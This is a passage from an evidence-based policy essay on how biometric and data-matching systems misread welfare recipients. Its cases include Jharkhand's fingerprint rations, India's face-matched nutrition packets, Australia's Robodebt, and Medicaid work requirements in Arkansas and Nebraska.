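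The results of the first phase fit this. Households in the comparison areas received benefits worth 463 rupees a month, and those in the fingerprint areas received about one rupee less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Government spending didn't fall, and neither did leakage, which was about 20 percent in the comparison areas. People's average cost of collecting the food, including the value of their time, rose by 17 percent, from 41 rupees a month to 48. Wasted trips to the shop doubled, though only from about one per household every eight months to one every four.

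Some people lost much more than that. In the comparison areas, 15 percent of households got nothing in a typical month, and fingerprint checks raised the figure by 2.4 percentage points. That estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, but the result is much clearer for the 23 percent of households that had not linked their cards before the trial. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 points. That comes to 2.3 points across all households, so this group could account for nearly the whole increase. These households were also poorer and less educated than the others. Across the areas the sample represents, the 2.4-point increase comes to nearly 300,000 people.

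Places with a weak mobile signal did no worse, although many people had feared they would. The paperwork before the scan seems to have caused most of the damage in this phase.

Ideas for India's *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude* reports a higher estimate from an earlier survey of Jharkhand villages, which found that up to 20 percent of people were wrongly excluded where every sale needed a fingerprint. But the survey had no randomized comparison group, and the trial found that about 15 percent of households were getting nothing even without fingerprints. So the two studies' findings on how common exclusion was may be closer than they seem, and the trial gives a better idea of how much the scanners added.

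There was also little fraud of the kind that scanners can detect. At most 3 percent of ration cards belonged to ghosts, a far smaller share than on the job-guarantee lists in Andhra Pradesh. Dealers in Jharkhand mostly stole from real customers, and a fingerprint check doesn't stop a dealer from giving a customer less than she is owed.

### When the state cut the grain

Reconciliation did reduce the amount of grain the state sent out, but part of the reduction came from people's food. By then every area had scanners. The areas that had got them early had 11 months of records, and the others had two:

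| | Scanners for 11 months | Scanners for 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of grain sent, first month | 37% | 19% |
| How much of that fall was leakage | 66% | 78% |
| How much was lost benefits | 34% | 22% |
| Average fall over four months | 17% | 9% |
| How much of that fall was leakage | 51% | 66% |
| How much was lost benefits | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in the share of people getting nothing, first month | 13 points | 4.3 points |

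The state began reconciliation everywhere at once, so these figures come from a before-and-after comparison, not from the lottery. They are still fairly convincing, because the state did not reconcile sugar, salt or kerosene, and deliveries of those didn't drop when grain deliveries did.

The early areas did worse because the state deducted grain that dealers should have had left over from earlier months. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of a dealer who hands out 85 percent of his grain each month. After eight months the records show him holding 120 percent of a month's supply, so the state sends him nothing. His customers still get their grain if he has kept the surplus, but they get none if he sold it months ago. On average, the state held dealers in the early areas responsible for 7,715 kilograms of grain, compared with 3,346 in the other areas.

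Some customers also scanned their fingerprints to confirm receiving more grain than they got, which made the biometric record wrong. They had a reason to do this, because a dealer who appeared to have handed out less grain would get less the next month, and the customers might too.

Dealers and customers hated the policy, and the state suspended it after four months. In the 2025 version of their study, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that 1.5 to 2 million people lost access to their food at some point during the two phases. According to the researchers, officials who looked only at spending often mistook the fall in deliveries for a fall in theft.

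Meanwhile, between October 2016 and May 2018, the state deleted about 144,000 ration cards in the study districts, or 6 percent of the total. Cards without an Aadhaar link were far more likely to be deleted. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 88 percent of the deleted cards belonged to real households. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critical response to the trial on the website Ideas for India, the economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi note that the state listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its major achievements. They say that the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger, was among those that lost a card.

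### Would a gentler rollout have worked?

Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on two decisions that a government could have avoided. The state required fingerprints within months without an effective manual override, and it held dealers responsible for old stock.

To study the second decision, the researchers used the lottery, which had determined which areas had scanners for longer and so which dealers had larger balances against them. They measured how the harm grew with the balance and estimated the effect at a balance of zero. In the first month, benefits fell by 62 rupees where the average balance was 7,715 kilograms and by 20 rupees where it was 3,346. A straight line through those two points gives a rough estimate at zero, a *gain* of about 12 rupees. The researchers' fuller calculation gives a gain of 7 rupees, too small to distinguish from no change, and a 77 percent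 fall in leakage. If the state had forgiven the old balances, it might have stopped most of the theft without reducing the food people received on average.

Drèze and colleagues call this very speculative. They also doubt that the fall in leakage was a real improvement. If a dealer hands out grain he had stored since spring, his customers receive more in July than the government sent him that month. Measured leakage then falls, although he may be stealing as much of each new delivery as before. The researchers describe the result as a temporary recovery of past losses. By the fourth month, leakage was above its earlier trend.

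In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar reply that enforcement had become lax by then, so the later months are poor evidence of what the policy does when a state carries it out. They add that dealers who got scanners early expected the going bribe for a shop license to fall by 72 percent, presumably because they thought stealing was about to get harder. This is useful evidence, though only about a third of the dealers answered the question.

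The extrapolation to zero seems reasonable, since about 15 percent of shops had balances close to zero. But it estimates only the average, and it takes the fingerprint requirement as given. There could be a small average gain even if some people got nothing.

This could happen to Olasi, a widow whom Drèze and colleagues describe. She lives alone, and the scanner can't read her fingerprints. Before reconciliation, the dealer gave her rice anyway, because the state would send him more the next month regardless. The same lax accounting also allowed him to steal. After reconciliation, any rice he gives her without a scan counts as rice he still has, so he in effect pays for it himself. Neither a slower rollout nor forgiving old balances would help her.

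The state could let dealers record sales manually and replace the grain sold that way. But a dealer could then record manual sales to people who never came. Suppose three of his 100 households can't use the scanner and 15 others don't collect their rations. If the state allows no manual sales, the three households go hungry and he steals nothing this way. If it allows unlimited manual sales, all three eat and he can steal 15 rations. If it allows five a month, all three can eat and he can steal two.

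Some exclusion is built into any check that people must pass to get food, unless there is a way around it, and a way around it lets some theft back in. But the balance between exclusion and theft depends greatly on the rule. Allowing five manual sales a month is much better than allowing none or an unlimited number, and a state that phoned a few of the customers in those sales could do better still.

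There is some evidence that offering fallbacks works in practice. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a study of Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh, where the same food program used Aadhaar but offered several fallbacks, and few people reported being excluded because of Aadhaar. Jharkhand also moved much faster than the Smartcard program had. Within six months, more than 90 percent of households said their shop was using the scanner. Only 44 percent of the people surveyed in Jharkhand liked the reforms, less than half the share who had liked the Smartcards.

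### What governments usually do

The critics could accept all this and still oppose the next scheme. *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (Drèze, Khera and Somanchi 2020), their last contribution to the exchange, says that Jharkhand's government is very unlikely to become more sensitive to the people it serves soon. Even if an adviser to that government might recommend fingerprints with better safeguards, an adviser to the customers might tell them to resist, because they will probably get the fingerprints without the safeguards. The critics also warn that the national government is spreading what they call the "ultimatum method", in which officials set a deadline for linking a card and cut off people who miss it.

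Muralidharan and colleagues are closer to this view than the tone of the exchange suggests. They think Jharkhand and Andhra Pradesh got different results mainly because Jharkhand wanted to save money and Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service. Neither side thinks the scanner itself determined the result. The two sides disagree about how often a government will aim to improve the service, as Andhra Pradesh did.

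Two states can't settle that, but more evidence is now available. When India's Supreme Court allowed governments to require Aadhaar for welfare in 2018, it told them to provide overrides. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, which covers a parliamentary report of July 2026, says that 99.8 percent of ration cards are linked to Aadhaar and that the authorities removed 68 million cards between 2013 and 2025. The committee counts the removals as better targeting. Many of those cards must have belonged to people who had died, moved or registered twice, but the total doesn't show how many belonged to families like Santoshi Kumari's.

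A high rate of linking is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because deleting unlinked cards also raises the rate. If 90 of 100 households have linked their cards, the state can reach 100 percent by helping the other ten link theirs or by deleting their unlinked cards.

The latest round looks much like an ultimatum. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million 'inactive' ration cards from October* (2026), the national government planned to disable the cards and give holders three months to verify themselves and get them back. By late October, one state wanted more time, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026). The three-month window is an improvement on Jharkhand, where critics say nobody told holders that their cards were gone, but holders still lose the card first and have to prove their case afterwards. If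 "inactive" means that nobody has been collecting the food, it is also weak evidence that the holders don't want it. When researchers in Jharkhand asked households why they never collected their rations, only 1 percent said they hadn't tried because they didn't need them.

This record supports the critics' forecast, at least where a government's main aim is to save money, as it was in Australia's Robodebt scheme. But it isn't a fair sample of governments, because schemes that go smoothly get less attention from economists and reporters.

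### A face that has to match

India's second large experiment with food and biometrics involves mothers and small children. About 1.4 million village centers, called anganwadis, give out food packets for pregnant women, nursing mothers and children under three. The women who run the centers record their work in a government phone app, Poshan Tracker. Since July 1, 2025, they have had to use the app to match a woman's face before handing over her packet. They could previously skip this step, but Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women’s nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* reports that an update removed the "skip" option.

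A woman first registers with her Aadhaar number and a one-time password, which is sent to whatever phone is on her Aadhaar record. According to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*, the ministry says she does this once in her life and then needs only a face match each month. But a worker in Delhi told Down To Earth that she had to repeat the whole process, including the password, for every delivery. For children up to six, the app checks the face of a parent or guardian, so if a mother's face doesn't match, her child can miss a meal too.

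Getting a face scan to match a stored photograph can take some work. *When A Face Scan Decides Who Eats And Who Keeps Their Job* (Rizwan, 2025) describes a woman in Delhi, eight months pregnant, on her third visit in three days. She had already come without lipstick, and the worker suggested that she pull her scarf over her head because she had worn it that way in the photograph. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a worker in a Bihar village telling another woman to take her scarf off. In the same article, women wipe away sweat, move toward the light in the doorway, hold their faces straight and blink on command. Both workers were trying to make the woman look like her old photograph, and neither was following a rule about scarves.

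Some of the photographs are years old. Renu, a 26-year-old in Jharkhand whose name Rizwan changed, had one from when she was 18. Her husband had the phone listed on her record and was working on a building site in Delhi, so she couldn't receive the password either. She lost her place on the list ten weeks after giving birth. Preeti, in Bihar, was nine months pregnant and anemic and had gone four months without the packets. She had twice traveled four kilometers to update her photograph, and both times officials told her the server was down. She also realized that a new photograph wouldn't solve the problem because her face would change again after the birth.

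Nobody outside the government seems to know how accurate the matching is. A researcher who examined the app for Rizwan found a Google tool in it that detects whether a picture contains a face. Google said the tool can't recognize individuals, so other software presumably does the matching. The ministry has not said whether anyone tested the system on pregnant women before it became compulsory.

The workers answer to supervisors who watch a dashboard. Several workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted the dashboard to show "100% FRS completion" (FRS is the facial recognition system) and had them replace women who kept failing the scan, at least three or four per center, with new names that would pass. Shyamla Devi, who runs a center in Jharkhand, said her center had lost nearly ten women and she had orders to take at least four children off the list. In her area, women had to come for scans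 even during two months when there was no food to distribute, because those who stayed away might be dropped from the list. A union official told Down To Earth that the state officials pressuring the workers feared losing money from the national government.

A few workers find ways around this at their own risk. One in Delhi made three evening visits to a new mother whose face wouldn't match, then gave her the food and recorded it by hand, hoping her supervisor would understand. Devi still feeds the children she had to remove, using food she gets for the others. That may become harder, because Rizwan quotes a supervisor's message warning that future supplies for children aged three to six would depend on how many had passed the face check. This is the same reconciliation, with face checks instead of fingerprints, and it would put Devi in the same position as Olasi's dealer.

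Rizwan interviewed more than 15 workers in three states and was looking for failures, so these accounts can show how people lose their food but not how many do.

### What the numbers count

The most widely repeated figure is that barely half of those eligible were getting their food through the system at the end of 2025. It comes from Madhukalya's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* (a crore is ten million), which cites ministry sources. According to those sources, 47.3 million people were on the list, 45.1 million had done the paperwork and 27.9 million had received food using face recognition. The article gives the last two figures as 91.38 and 52.68 percent, but they are 95 and 59 percent of the 47.3 million on the list. The article's percentages may have been calculated from a different total.

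Rizwan describes the remaining 19.4 million people as "locked out", but the figure counts everyone the app did not record as served, not just those whose faces it rejected. Some surely were locked out. But about 2.2 million hadn't finished the paperwork and so hadn't reached a face match, and the other 17.2 million may have gone unrecorded for various reasons. Their center may have had no food, like Devi's, they may not have come that month, or a worker may have fed them without using the app.

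The newer figures look far better. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87 percent of people on the list had completed registration and face matching in June 2026, and Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir* gives the same national rate. That left 932,322 people who had not completed both steps. State rates ranged from 99.94 percent in Karnataka to 74.99 percent in Arunachal Pradesh, a mountainous state on the border with China.

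It would be a mistake to conclude that the system went from serving 59 percent of people to serving 98 percent in six months, because the 59 percent had received food and the 98 percent had passed a check. A fairer comparison uses the number who had completed registration each time:

| | On the list | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 49.1 million | 36.9 million | 75% |
| December 2025 | 47.3 million | 45.1 million | 95% |
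| June 2026 | 43.7 million | 42.8 million | 98% |

Between December and June, the number of registered people fell by about 2.3 million. The share rose because this number fell faster than the numerator. The fall may have innocent causes. Children grow too old for the packets, mothers stop nursing, and the ministry may have deleted duplicates, which is one purpose of the system. But the share would also rise if supervisors across the country were doing what Rizwan's workers described, since deleting names raises it just as deleting ration cards does. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

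Two members of parliament asked the ministry how many people had gone without food, or got it late, because of the app, the face match or the password. The ministry answered with the 97.87 percent figure. One of the members, Mansoor Ali Khan, said he would ask again. IANS's *'Poshan Tracker' logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026) reports that 55 million of the 89.3 million people registered were fed for at least 15 days in May. But that count covers the whole nutrition program, not just the packets, and doesn't include the reasons anyone missed out. Kesharwani's *Anganwadis* found that nutrition coverage was falling in the state of Madhya Pradesh while Aadhaar verification stood at 99.93 percent.

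Evidence of the benefits is just as hard to find. The ministry told parliament in *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) that face recognition ensures that food goes only to the intended person, and that the program has "no entry barriers". According to The Week's *'Lies misinformation' WCD minister slams Congress for criticising use of tech* (2025), the minister said that all of every 100 rupees now reaches the intended recipients. But the ministry has not published a count of the false claims it has stopped, and Reetika Khera, one of the critics in the Jharkhand debate, told Rizwan that there is no reliable estimate of how much was going missing before. In Jharkhand, by contrast, there was a measured gain to weigh against the losses.

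### A transition that doesn't end

The ministry has made some concessions. Since February 2026, pregnant women and nursing mothers have been able to register with another document, such as a voter card or a bank passbook, if a supervisor approves it. A woman who can't get to the center can nominate someone to collect for her, and workers can match faces without an internet connection. These changes should help people like Renu, whose trouble started with the password. They help less when a woman's face doesn't match, because those who use the other documents still have to pass face recognition, according to Rizwan.

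The argument that the trouble lies in the transition is also weaker for the nutrition program than it was for grain. A household in Jharkhand had to link its card only once, and by May 2018 nearly all the remaining cards were linked. But newly pregnant women join the nutrition program every month. They often register with a photograph from before they were married, and their faces then change during the months when they need the food. However slowly a government rolled this out, some women would still be in Preeti's position every year.

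The simplest way to feed these women anyway would be to restore the "skip" option and let a worker who has known a woman for years confirm who she is. The worker might sometimes lie, but she could steal only a packet of wheat mix, and the ministry could investigate any center that skipped unusually often. The option existed until June 2025, so the technology does not rule it out.

A skip button would soon be useless, however, if supervisors went on treating each skipped scan as a failure. The ministry would have to stop ranking centers by the share of faces matched and find out who is getting food. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that governments call random samples of people and ask whether they got their food. For the nutrition program, the most useful people to ask would be those no longer on the list. A random sample of a thousand of them would be enough to estimate, to within about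 three percentage points, the share who still qualified. Somebody would have to visit many of them in person, though, since the phone number on the record often belongs to a husband working in another city.

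## Can people who are misread get the record corrected?

Any system that sorts people by their records will misread some of them, however carefully it is designed, so it matters a great deal whether those people can get the mistake fixed. Three cases show how much the outcome can vary: a debt-collection scheme in Australia, a reporting rule for health insurance in Arkansas, and the color codes that governed movement in China during the COVID-19 pandemic. None of them needed advanced AI, and the Australian scheme used little more than division, so the harm did not come from a model too complicated to understand. If people struggled to get a simple calculation corrected, they would probably find it even harder to contest a model whose workings no one could show them.

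### How an average became a debt

Australian law bases each benefit payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, so that somebody who loses her job gets help while she has no wages. But employers could report a worker's pay to the tax office as one total for the whole financial year. Between 2015 and 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared these totals with what people had declared while on benefits. When the two didn't match and nobody explained the difference, a computer spread the employer's total evenly over the period, a method called *income averaging*.

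Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefits. She correctly declares no income for those fortnights, and her employer correctly reports A$19,500 for the year. The computer divides A$19,500 by 26 and assigns her A$750 in every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no wages.

Suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$150 (the real rules were more complicated). She would have been entitled to only A$250 on an income of A$750, so the computer calculates that the government overpaid her by A$300 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$3,900, and the scheme's 10 percent penalty raises it to A$4,290, even though she owes nothing.

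Both records in this example are accurate. The mistake is using a yearly total to estimate pay for a given fortnight, which works only for people whose pay never changes. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official figures from 2014 showing that about 53 percent of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. It also quotes a student who worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study. The department averaged the student's wages over the whole year, including the months on a student benefit.

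### Who had to find the payslips

A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later established how the scheme worked. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had compared tax and benefit records for years, but had used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

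Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by treating the averaged figure as correct unless the recipient could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since gone out of business, and some people were too embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand the same documents itself.

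People who did not answer the first letter usually ended up with a debt calculated from their averaged income. Many never saw the letter, because the department sent it to old addresses or to online accounts they did not check. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Staff had left the responsible division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

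Replying could be just as bad. The letter asked people to confirm the employer's figure, and many did because it was right, but nobody warned them that the computer would then average it. By late January 2017 the scheme had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so people who could easily have spotted the mistake had no way to check it.

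The government had a reason to want more checks. It had found 866,857 possible overpayments over three years, or about 289,000 a year, and officers could review only about 7 percent of that annual number. But a mismatch does not prove an overpayment, as the woman in the example shows. The commission also thought the old reviews had probably recovered most of the money already, since officers had started with the largest discrepancies.

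### Winning a case without changing the rule

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of calculating payments would not change. By January 2017 the press had published many stories about wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The government insisted that the system was sound and kept it running for almost three more years.

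Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In a number of cases, tribunal members ruled that an average income could not by itself prove a debt. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, the department then corrected those people's cases but went on averaging everybody else's income. It did not challenge the rulings at a higher level of the tribunal, which would have tested the method. The tribunal did not publish its lower-level decisions, so the next person to appeal was unlikely to know about them.

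The same thing almost happened in the Federal Court in 2019. Masterton challenged her debt, and the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case. This corrected her record without changing the method that had produced the debt. A right of appeal can help a bad rule survive, because each successful appeal removes someone able and willing to fight it.

However, the department's lawyers sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who confirmed in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on it that November.

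### Proving the harm afterwards

In *Prygodicz*, the class action over Robodebt, the court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking it from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It announced refunds in 2020, and a court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. This led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which the judge approved on June 23, 2026 (Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The second settlement includes A$475 million for compensation.

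The second settlement again raised the question of who must prove what. Most people who paid money they didn't owe can get A$1,750 without any evidence, since the government's records show that it took the money. Those who faced a false demand but never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anybody who wants more has to document the loss, and compensation for psychiatric illness can reach A$50,000. One objector told the court that people in severe hardship often couldn't afford a doctor at the time, so they have no medical records. Beach accepted that some claims need proof, because the money is limited and unfounded claims would use it up.

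Both arguments have some force, but the delay is hard to defend. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individually assessed claims should begin in mid-2028. A person who repaid a false debt in 2016 could wait twelve years for full compensation. People also had to register by May 2026. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 did, fewer than a third of the people who had received unlawful debts.

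### Losing insurance for want of a report

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to make some adults work to keep Medicaid. People aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month working, training, looking for a job or volunteering, unless they were exempt, for example because of disability, pregnancy or caring for a relative. If the state couldn't confirm from its own data that they complied or were exempt, they had to report every month on a website. Anyone who missed three months in a year lost coverage. The state removed about 18,000 people before a federal judge halted the rule in spring 2019.

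In *Medicaid Work Requirements*, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019) surveyed low-income adults by phone in late 2018 and compared the answers with a similar survey from 2016. They looked at how coverage changed for Arkansans in their thirties and forties relative to other Arkansans, and checked whether the same gap opened in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. Among the Arkansans in their thirties and forties, the share with Medicaid or a related subsidized plan fell by 13.2 percentage points more than expected from this comparison. The share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points, and employment didn't change detectably.

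The true fall in coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23 points, and only 14 percent of the people contacted completed the survey. But the state's own count of removals implies a fall of about 12 points, which is close to the survey's estimate.

More than 95 percent of the people the rule targeted already met it or should have been exempt. Sommers and colleagues estimate that 3.9 percent of the roughly 140,000 low-income adults in the age group, or about 5,500 people, had no qualifying activity or exemption. The state had removed nearly 17,000 people by December, so even if it had removed all 5,500, about two in three removals would have been mistakes. Some people may have exaggerated how much they worked, but only a great deal of exaggeration would change the conclusion.

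Arkansas tried to limit the burden by using existing data, which spared two thirds of the people affected from reporting. Of the survey respondents whom the state had told to report, only about half did so regularly. Many had no internet access, and KFF Health News' *Study* notes that the website closed at 9 p.m. every day. But the most common reason for not reporting was that people thought they didn't meet the requirement. Judging by their other answers, all 22 who gave this reason did meet it. An appeal process would not have helped them, because they didn't know there was a mistake to appeal.

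Officials also misinterpreted how few people reapplied. Alex Azar, then the federal health secretary, noted that only 1,452 of the 18,000 had done so, and took this as a strong sign that the others had found jobs with insurance. India's government reasoned similarly when it called uncollected ration cards "inactive". If the rule had led many Arkansans to find work, the survey should have shown a rise in employment, but it didn't.

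*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas*, a follow-up by Sommers, Chen and colleagues, found that coverage had mostly recovered by late 2019. But regaining coverage doesn't undo the harm of going without treatment in the meantime. Of 117 people who had lost coverage in the past year, 56 percent had put off care because of its cost and 64 percent had delayed taking medication. Not all of them had lost coverage because of the work rule, but people who had kept theirs reported such problems much less often.

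### The same rule for most of the country

A 2025 federal law extends a similar requirement to most states from January 2027. It applies to the nearly 20 million adults who joined Medicaid through their states' expansions, though many will be exempt. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that states will check these adults twice a year instead of once, and that supporters expect the law to save $300 billion over a decade. *The role of nonfinancial factors*, a paper on official coverage projections, distinguishes two ways such rules reduce enrollment, by making some people ineligible and by deterring eligible people with paperwork. As with Jharkhand's grain, a fall in spending won't show which of the two is happening.

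Some states warned that they wouldn't be ready. In November the federal government offered them a grace period until July 2027. During it, they must check whether people meet the Medicaid work requirement but need not deny or end anyone's coverage for failing it (Landi (2026), in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*). States have until December 11 to decide whether to take the offer, and Iowa has already declined. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes altogether.

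The grace period is a sensible precaution because it lets a state find out whom its computers misread before anyone loses insurance. Arizona had no such period when the same law tightened the work rules for food assistance, and the number of Arizonans receiving that assistance fell by about half in little over a year. State officials blamed the drop on their own difficulty carrying out the new rules.

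Nebraska started the Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026, and it applies to about 70,000 people in the state. KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reports the state's estimate that about 72 percent of them won't have to do anything, because databases already show that they work or are exempt. In July an official put the figure at 74 percent, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026), which adds that many other states have older systems and will confirm a smaller share of people automatically.

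These figures are only a little better than the two thirds that Arkansas managed. Georgetown CCF, a research center that opposes the requirement, says that as many as 28,000 Nebraskans may have to prove that they comply (*The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here*, 2026). Nebraska lets people declare some things themselves, which the center expects to help a little. But a group of health centers there that usually enrolls about 15 people a month in Medicaid enrolled none in May (Grabenstein, *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*, 2026). That is a small number from one month, but a count of people removed from the program would miss this kind of loss.

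Data matching works best for people with long records. Several states plan to identify people who are too ill to work from their past medical claims. KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* reports that officials worry new applicants won't have any claims, and that new members probably won't have usable ones at their first six-month check. A man who never saw a doctor because he had no insurance until last month may look healthy in the data.

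### Correcting a color at the gate

China's health code gave people a green, yellow or red code on their phones, based on their estimated risk of spreading COVID-19. Staff checked the codes at the entrances to places such as stations and housing compounds. In *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2022), the sociologist Chuncheng Liu describes how checkpoint staff both enforced the classifications and corrected them in practice.

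Suppose a woman's code turns yellow because the software has placed her in a district with an outbreak, when she only passed through it on a train. A guard who sees her every morning can look at her ticket and let her in within a minute, without her needing a lawyer or a payslip. The guard supplies the sort of practical knowledge that Scott thought formal systems depend on, and does roughly what the paper list did for Indian workers without a Smartcard.

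But her code is still yellow, so at the next station, where nobody knows her, she has to persuade somebody else. The guard's help also depends on his goodwill, and he could use the same discretion to turn away a stranger with a green code because he doesn't like her accent. The stranger couldn't easily appeal, since there would be no record of what he did. Because nobody tells the programmers, the software will go on misplacing train passengers. In Masterton's case, by contrast, the department did correct her official record, but only after she had gone to court.

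The health code also differs from the other two cases in who is harmed by leniency. If the guard wrongly lets an infected traveler through, other passengers may catch the virus, whereas the treasury loses some money if Australia wrongly cancels a debt. That makes it easier to justify requiring the traveler to prove that the code is wrong, at least for the few days that an infection might last.

### Records that spare people a form

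Records can also work in people's favor. When somebody's Medicaid comes up for renewal, federal rules require the state to check the information it already has first, such as wage records. If these show that she still qualifies, the state renews her coverage and tells her so. Otherwise, it sends her a form. A woman with a steady job may keep her insurance for years without submitting any proof, because she is already legible to the state.

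This uses much the same kind of data as Robodebt, but it triggers a payment when the data match and only a question when they don't. KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026) includes each state's renewal results among the data relevant to the new work rule, presumably because a state that can renew people's coverage automatically is also better able to check automatically whether they work.

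How the state treats people without a match then matters most. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 people meet a work rule, and that the state's databases confirm 720 of them. The other 240 get a form. If half of them don't return it, as roughly half of the Arkansans failed to report regularly, 120 people who qualify lose their insurance along with the 40 who don't, so three in four removals are mistakes. If better data let the state confirm 900 people, only 30 would lose coverage by mistake, so the matching is well worth improving.

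The state could also keep everyone insured until it had evidence that a particular person didn't qualify. None of the 960 would then lose coverage, and at worst the state would pay for 40 people it shouldn't.

Automatic renewal also has drawbacks. Nebraska plans to use medical claims and data held by credit rating agencies, which would reduce paperwork for residents but give the state more information about them. Residents may not learn what the databases contain until an error affects them. And if a state renews somebody by mistake, it might later demand the money back in a bill much like a Robodebt, unless the law protects people who gave accurate information.

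### Who pays while the mistake stands

These cases differ less in how often the system misread people than in what happened next:

| | Who had to show the mistake | To whom | How quickly | Who bore the cost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The recipient, with old payslips | The department, then a tribunal | Often years, with general refunds only from 2020 | The recipient |
| Arkansas | The member, with a monthly report | A state website | Within three missed months | The member, without insurance |
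| Health code | The person at the gate | A guard | On the spot, but only at that gate | The person outside |
| Automatic renewal | The state, which checks its own records first | Nobody, if the records match | Before coverage runs out | The state, which keeps paying |

It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever can get the evidence more easily. For wages, that is usually the agency, which can ask the employer. But if a woman looks after her sick mother, there may be no record of it in any database, and only she can tell the state about it. The state then has to take her word, ask for a letter, or wrongly cut off some people like her. Taking people's word lets a few of them lie, and the state could estimate how many by checking a random sample of declarations.

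An agency has a reason to check a disputed decision quickly if it has to go on paying in the meantime. If it keeps the money until somebody proves a mistake, delay helps its budget. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government should not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. Some people who do owe money would dispute their debts just to gain time, but the government can wait for A$4,290 much more easily than somebody on benefits can go without it.

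The commission also wanted automated systems to come with a clear way to seek review, a plain explanation of how they work, and rules that independent experts can examine. It asked for the tribunal's important first-level decisions to be published, which would help one person's successful appeal benefit others with the same problem. An expert who saw Robodebt's rule could have found the error in minutes. A trained model may have no readable rule, so outsiders would have to test it on known cases, such as people with irregular pay, and compare its answers with those people's payslips.

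AI could make records easier to correct. Six states plan to use it to process documents and match data under the new Medicaid rule, CBS News reports, and software that can read a photographed payslip could spare people a lot of typing. But AI can also increase the number of accusations. Officers at an Australian department used to review about 20,000 files a year. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, and it later had to bring in many temporary staff to handle the replies.

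## Can people refuse to be recorded at work?

An employee may want her employer not to record her at all, whereas a person on benefits usually wants the government's record of her to be correct. Asking not to be recorded can put the employee's job at risk.

Suppose the home-care agency asks Dolores to wear a wristband that vibrates when she lifts Mr. Pruitt in a way that could hurt her back. The wristband also registers when she sits down, so the agency could use it to compare her with other aides. A company that builds lifting robots might want to buy the recordings to help develop a machine that could replace her. She could sensibly agree to one of these uses and refuse the others.

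### Recording for safety

Some devices are clearly worth wearing at work, such as a personal gas monitor, which can warn a worker about gas she may be unable to smell. Few people would object to carrying one. The evidence of benefit is weaker for newer devices, including sensors that track posture or estimate fatigue from a worker's heartbeat.

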